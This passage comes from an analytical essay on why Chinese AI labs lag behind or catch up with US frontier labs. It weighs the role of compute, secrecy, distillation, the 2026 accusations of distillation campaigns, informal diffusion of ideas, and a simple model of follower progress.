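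The best model in the earliest part of the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the latest part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The equation splits the improvement as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
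| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that increase alone would have produced more than the whole improvement between them. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and put the share at the frontier at roughly 80–90%. Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the drop.

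The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If its figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, still far more than anything else. Compute also dominated when the analysis was repeated without the models whose figures came from this website.

A shortage of chips lengthens lags most for models that need a huge training run, and this biases the comparison in both directions. OpenAI published GPT-3's recipe, but Chinese labs struggled to pay for the training, so publication looks less useful than it was. GPT-4 and probably Mythos also took very large runs, so the chip shortage may have caused some of the delay that seems to come from secrecy. DeepSeek needed only modest compute to add reasoning to V3, and it matched o1 in mathematics within 130 days.

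### Why the company effect does not measure secrecy

The company term in the equation might look like the value of a lab's secrets. Mertens and colleagues converted it into an amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(company effect / 0.79)

Microsoft's effect of 1.41 means its models did as well as small developers' models that used about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 corresponds to 2.3 times as much compute.

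But the term includes everything that a company does consistently well, such as collecting good data, engineering carefully or learning from a stronger model. A company that distils from a rival can have a large company effect without any secret of its own, and a company that publishes its methods can still keep its effect. Most of the scores came from a leaderboard for open-weight models, so the term largely compares companies that had released their model weights.

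The estimates are least precise for the labs that withhold the most. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error runs from a fifth as efficient to several hundred times as efficient. The estimates also depend on which models are included. Microsoft is 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek across all the models, but only about 1.3 times as efficient in a separate analysis of the main developers' larger models.

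Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, though each company presumably knew its own secrets. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, so their results don't cover the technique that OpenAI withheld with o1.

### Whether copying makes up for fewer chips

Epoch AI considered whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. A new technique narrows the gap only if it improves that lab's efficiency more than the leader's. If a published technique doubles training efficiency for both, a leader with ten units of compute can do what used to take 20, and a follower with one unit can do what used to take two, so the leader can still do ten times as much.

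Copying also takes time. A follower that learned a method on the day a model came out would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do research even if they copy. Epoch AI concluded that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but said a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change this.

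That conclusion applies to keeping level with a leader that keeps improving. A catch-up lag ends when the follower reaches the leader's old position, which is easier because everyone's methods improve in the meantime. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold in about 19 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 22 months, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a given model in that time using only methods known across the field.

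Chinese labs have recently been much quicker than that. They may have had better methods than the average lab, bought more chips while they were catching up, or started with less than a tenfold disadvantage in the training run itself. They may also have learned from the leader's outputs.

The choice of test can hide a shortage of compute altogether. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that richer and poorer developers eventually converge on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but that the gap persists or grows on many measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

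Under one set of scaling estimates, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors. When the leader gets 98% on a test, the follower gets about 97%, which looks like a match. When the leader gets 70%, the follower gets about 60%. Claims that a follower has matched the leader therefore tend to come too early when they are based on nearly solved tests, whether or not the leader published its method.

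### How much distillation saves

Distillation requires only access to a model's outputs, so it should make grade 4 techniques easier to match than grade 5 ones. It also makes withholding a recipe look less effective than it would be if the lab that developed it also kept the model private.

Small models can gain a great deal from a stronger model's working. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, using worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models:

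| Training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from a stronger model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The jump on GSM8K probably comes from the model starting to write out its working at all, which it could have learned from many teacher models. On MATH, training on worked solutions raised its score by at most five points more than training on the answers alone. Summaries of the working also helped, though less than the full text, so hiding the raw chain of thought gives only partial protection.

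Estimates for large models are rougher. Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad set of skills. One piece of evidence was Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only part of its training. The reduction depends heavily on the subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's models, the gain on MATH was equivalent to at least a hundredfold increase in the original training compute, but the gain on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to only a several-fold increase.

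If several-fold means threefold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs only another 3.3-fold improvement from shared progress. At the rate above, this would cut its wait from about 22 months to about 12. The calculation leaves out any growth in the lab's compute and assumes that a saving measured on benchmarks carries over to general ability. Epoch AI cautioned that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

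Some larger savings don't depend on access to closed American models. In the stricter technical form of distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student model writes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer's report that this method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to a model don't reveal the probabilities the method requires. A Chinese lab can use it with its own models or open-weight ones.

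### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Competitors can evidently start learning from the outputs of a model built with withheld techniques as soon as it goes on sale.

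Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the original figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and said it had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

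China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment as of June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Even if its counts are right, they don't measure how much those companies' models improved.

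Interconnects estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could considerably improve the later stages of a model's training, since Olmo 3's comparable dataset had about 20 billion tokens. But most of the tokens went to MiniMax, and DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. Interconnects did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese labs' later-stage training, or expect its effect to be easy to measure in months.

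Nathan Lambert gave a reason for expecting the effect of distillation to shrink. In *How distillation is used today*, he wrote that labs mainly use a stronger model's answers to get started in a new subject, before a long period of filtering data and reinforcement learning. Those answers can't replace reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. He also thought Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Fable 5 to have learned much from it.

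Other commentators expect Chinese labs to cope without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it helpful but far from the main source of their progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies that have plenty of data.

Anthropic is more concerned about distillation. It reported that in its own experiments, distillation substantially improved coding, reasoning and agent skills with fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected. The White House took a middle position in an April memo, saying distilled models only appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave GLM-5.1's cyber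 skills as a counterexample.

Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. If distillation explains much of Chinese labs' speed, they should take longer to match Mythos than a model they can query. The long lag forecast for Mythos fits that prediction, but DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's Olympiad model even though it was private too.

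### Ideas that spread without a paper

Job moves, word of mouth and leaks, such as the apparent one about GPT-4's architecture, shorten the lags for withheld techniques but barely affect those for published ones. The observed difference is therefore smaller than it would be under perfect secrecy. But Epoch AI noted that ideas and people also flow towards the richer labs. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

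*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, estimates how much insiders know that outsiders don't. Buck works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. His median guess in 2026 was that a job at a leading AI company would be as useful to him as learning things 2.5 months earlier than he otherwise would. The median guess among the company employees he asked was similar.

This estimate is about information useful for making AI safe, and Buck hears a lot of industry gossip. A researcher in Beijing may hear less, and the technical secrets that matter most for building a model may stay secret longer. Labs also need time to use a method after learning it. If outsiders learn a method after 2.5 months and then need 3 months to train a model, the lag is already 5.5 months. That is close to many of the lags for withheld techniques, although neither the 2.5 months nor the 3 months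 comes from measuring how Chinese labs learn.

Labs often make the same discoveries independently, which also shortens the lag for a withheld technique. Buck and Anders report that Anthropic and OpenAI knew the main result of DeepMind's 2022 research on balancing model size and training data before DeepMind published it. But they also report hearing that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If a Chinese lab was already working on a technique when an American lab announced it, a short lag is better evidence that the two labs had similar interests than that secrets spread easily.

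When Chinese labs get training data may not depend on whether techniques are published. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the industry who spoke to the author in Beijing say that an American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples, with one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese labs could buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. They also say that several labs built on DeepSeek's open models instead of starting from scratch.

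The author had not verified these claims and pointed out that Moonshot and Zhipu also do substantial training and engineering of their own. If the claims are right, part of the lag is due to the length of a supplier's contract, and that part would be the same whether or not the American lab published its method.

### Knowing that something is possible

When one lab first demonstrates a result, other labs learn that the effort can succeed, which Epoch AI compares to the first four-minute mile. Every lag in this comparison starts from that demonstration. The lags therefore show the effect of hiding a method already known to work, and exclude any effect of hiding the result itself.

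Measuring the lag from a model's announcement may leave out a large part of it. Buck and Anders date the work that led to o1 to November 2023 at the latest, about ten months before OpenAI announced the model. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics four months after the announcement, but 14 months after November 2023. No rival released a comparable reasoning model in the ten months before the announcement, and several did within months after it.

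Some of the contrast must have other causes. DeepSeek first had to finish V3, and OpenAI's model was probably much weaker in November 2023 than at launch. Still, counting the time to match a technique only from its announcement may understate how well secrecy worked. The bias is smaller for techniques that a lab announced soon after getting them to work, as OpenAI seems to have done with its Olympiad result.

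### Which secrets get into the sample

Labs have the most reason to withhold techniques that are valuable and hard to discover. Suppose easy techniques take three months to match and hard ones take eight, whether or not labs publish them. If labs publish the easy ones and withhold the hard ones, the withheld techniques will take five months longer to match, even though withholding them caused none of the delay.

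A technique's value can also shorten the time it takes to match, because rivals put more people and money into matching a technique that obviously matters, as they did with GPT-4. The two biases partly cancel, and seven cases are too few to show which is stronger.

The sample is also biased because it includes only withheld techniques that produced something visible, such as a minute-long video or an Olympiad score. It misses techniques that outsiders never notice, which by RAND's reasoning are the most likely to stay secret.

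Studying only the withheld techniques that are visible to outsiders can make secrecy seem to delay rivals less than it does. Suppose labs withhold ten techniques, and rivals match the five visible ones in four months and the five invisible ones in 24. The average lag is 14 months, but a sample of visible techniques would give four. Adding more famous cases wouldn't correct the bias.

Buck and Anders doubt that many such secrets exist, because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. But they add that open-weight developers probably distilled heavily, so a small gap in capability could hide a larger gap in methods. For example, a follower may be six months behind on benchmarks but further behind in knowing how to make the next advance.

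### How different causes produce the same lag

A simple model shows why a lag can't reveal how much a follower owes to its own research and how much to the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper about international agreements to pause AI development, describes the follower's progress like this:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

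Own research depends on the follower's compute and on how good its current models are. The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month. In a simplified case where the leader gains one point a month and the follower is six points behind, the follower keeps pace if its own research and diffusion add up to one point a month. Its lag is then six months, and many combinations give that result:

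| Own research (points a month) | δ | Diffusion (points a month) | Lag now | Lag one year after δ halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.3 | 6 months | 7.6 months |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.6 | 6 months | 8.7 months |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.9 | 6 months | 9.6 months |

All four followers look the same today. If greater secrecy by the leader halves δ, the follower that relies most on the leader falls more than three and a half months further behind within a year, while the one that relies on its own research is unaffected.

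More compute can also completely hide the effect of secrecy. The follower with a δ of 10% gains 0.4 points a month from its own research. If secrecy cuts δ to 5% while new chips raise that gain to 0.7 points, the follower still gains 0.7 + 0.05 × 6 = 1 point a month in total. The lag stays at six months, and an observer might conclude that secrecy had no effect. Something like this may have happened after 2020, when American labs published less and Chinese labs became richer.

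The follower's reliance on diffusion would show up if the leader stopped. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a follower that depends on it slows down near the end. With constant research speed, the time to catch a halted leader is:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap / own research)

For the four followers in the table, this gives 6, 7.1, 9.2 and 15.4 months. Gan used the relationship in reverse to estimate how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion. If a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped advancing, diffusion must supply about 80% of its progress. The share falls to 58% if the lag is eight months and rises to 94% if it is four.

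These percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates for China. The 12-month figure is a judgement that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even a reliable estimate of δ would not isolate the value of publishing, because δ also includes distillation, leaks, hiring and the knowledge that something is possible. A lab that stops publishing but keeps selling access to its models cuts off only the papers.
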